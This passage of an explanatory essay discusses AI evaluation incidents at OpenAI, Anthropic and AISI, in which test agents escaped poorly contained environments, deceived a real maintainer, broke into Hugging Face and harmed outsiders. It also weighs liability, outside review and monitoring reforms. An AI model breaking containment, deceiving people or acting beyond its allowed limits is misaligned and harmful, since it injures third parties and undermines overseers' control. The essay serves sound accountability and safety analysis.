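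It makes little difference to the dentist which company made the mistake. Halden decided to run a model without filters, chose the contractor, and wanted the results. If hiring a contractor cleared Halden, every developer would have a reason to outsource its most dangerous tests and ask few questions. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) advises organizations that buy AI models to ask how contracts between developers and testers divide responsibility and liability. Such a contract can settle who ultimately pays, but the dentist never signed it. Halden should pay her first and then argue with the contractor about the money.

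Anthropic told the contractor, Irregular, about the incidents three days after identifying them. That would usually be prompt, but a contractor also has duties to its other clients, and a fault in a shared environment may affect their tests in the meantime. The developer should therefore tell the contractor the same day.

### What other dangerous research requires

For decades, medical researchers and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms have had rules to protect other people. These rules differ between countries but commonly cover prior review, containment and notice. Rules on compensation are less consistent.

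In the US, an ethics board with at least one outside member must approve most federally funded research on human subjects, and participants normally have to consent. The maintainer in AISI's case looks a little like a research subject, because an agent studied and deceived a real person. But nobody planned the deception, so a board that reviewed only the intended experiment would have had no reason to object. To identify the risk, it would have had to ask what else the agents might do, and to whom. *The Menlo Report* extends concern to people outside the study, which would have included the maintainer.

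A microbiology laboratory is a better comparison, because its neighbors can't consent to each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health sets rules for genetic engineering at institutions it funds. A committee with at least two outside members reviews the work, the required containment depends on the risk, and the institution must report significant accidents within 30 days.

Neither Anthropic nor AISI describes any comparable outside review of its plans. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on the configuration of the environment to contain the test, when it needed several layers of defense. This was particularly risky because somebody else was supposed to secure the environment.

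All three organizations gave notice fairly quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, Anthropic took three days, and AISI told GitHub within a week. But Anthropic's victims could have gone three months without knowing anything was wrong, because nobody had read the records. A duty to report accidents therefore protects people only if testers also watch for accidents.

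Medicine offers less guidance on payment. EU countries must have a system for compensating people injured in drug trials. US rules for riskier research only require researchers to tell participants whether compensation is available. Anthropic says it is working to repair the damage with the two organizations it reached, but neither its post nor AISI's mentions paying anyone.

The dentist has a stronger claim than someone who joins a drug trial, because the trial participant could have refused. She should get her $6,000 even if Halden took every reasonable precaution. If Halden finds these payments too expensive, that suggests the test was more dangerous than it assumed.

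The best objection to such rules is that they would discourage testing. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a test without it may underestimate a model. If every test needed months of approval, developers might release models whose abilities nobody had measured, which could put many more people at risk. A committee could limit these delays by concentrating on tests that combine reduced safeguards, a model capable of serious hacking, and some possible connection to the outside world.

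### What the organizations changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It has since restricted network access and expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it's easier to design such monitoring in hindsight. It is also clarifying who may stop a test, which should help if staff again see what they saw on June 27.

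Anthropic paused outside organizations' hacking tests of unreleased models and asked every organization that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Tests should have no internet access by default. Before each evaluation, the tester should check the isolation, confirm that the task is solvable, and tell the model what it may and may not touch. A monitor should end any run that goes outside those limits. Anthropic has resumed the tests and says it follows the same rules itself. Unlike most voluntary standards, these rules can be enforced, because Anthropic can refuse testers access to its models.

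AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and is checking past tests for similar behavior. OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers. Irregular said it was strengthening the security of its tests, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Irregular has also promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

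### What critics still want

Each organization wrote most of these rules for itself after its own accident. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security specialists say that OpenAI's report doesn't settle what standards and governance the industry should adopt. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also have to change how the models behave, which contractors can't do for them.

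METR, the nonprofit that employs Wijk and Cotra, wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access investigators would need, including complete records, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models and search their training data.

The investigation at OpenAI had much narrower terms. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded its own response, so the researchers couldn't judge the decision of June 27. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. The researchers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

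Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. This affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic and AISI also plan to have METR review their incidents, so the same concern may arise again.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the researchers, for these terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US. The reader suggested that if companies won't agree to that, the law should require it for sufficiently severe incidents. An investigator with that authority could examine the June 27 decision without OpenAI's permission and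 wouldn't need to worry about being invited back.
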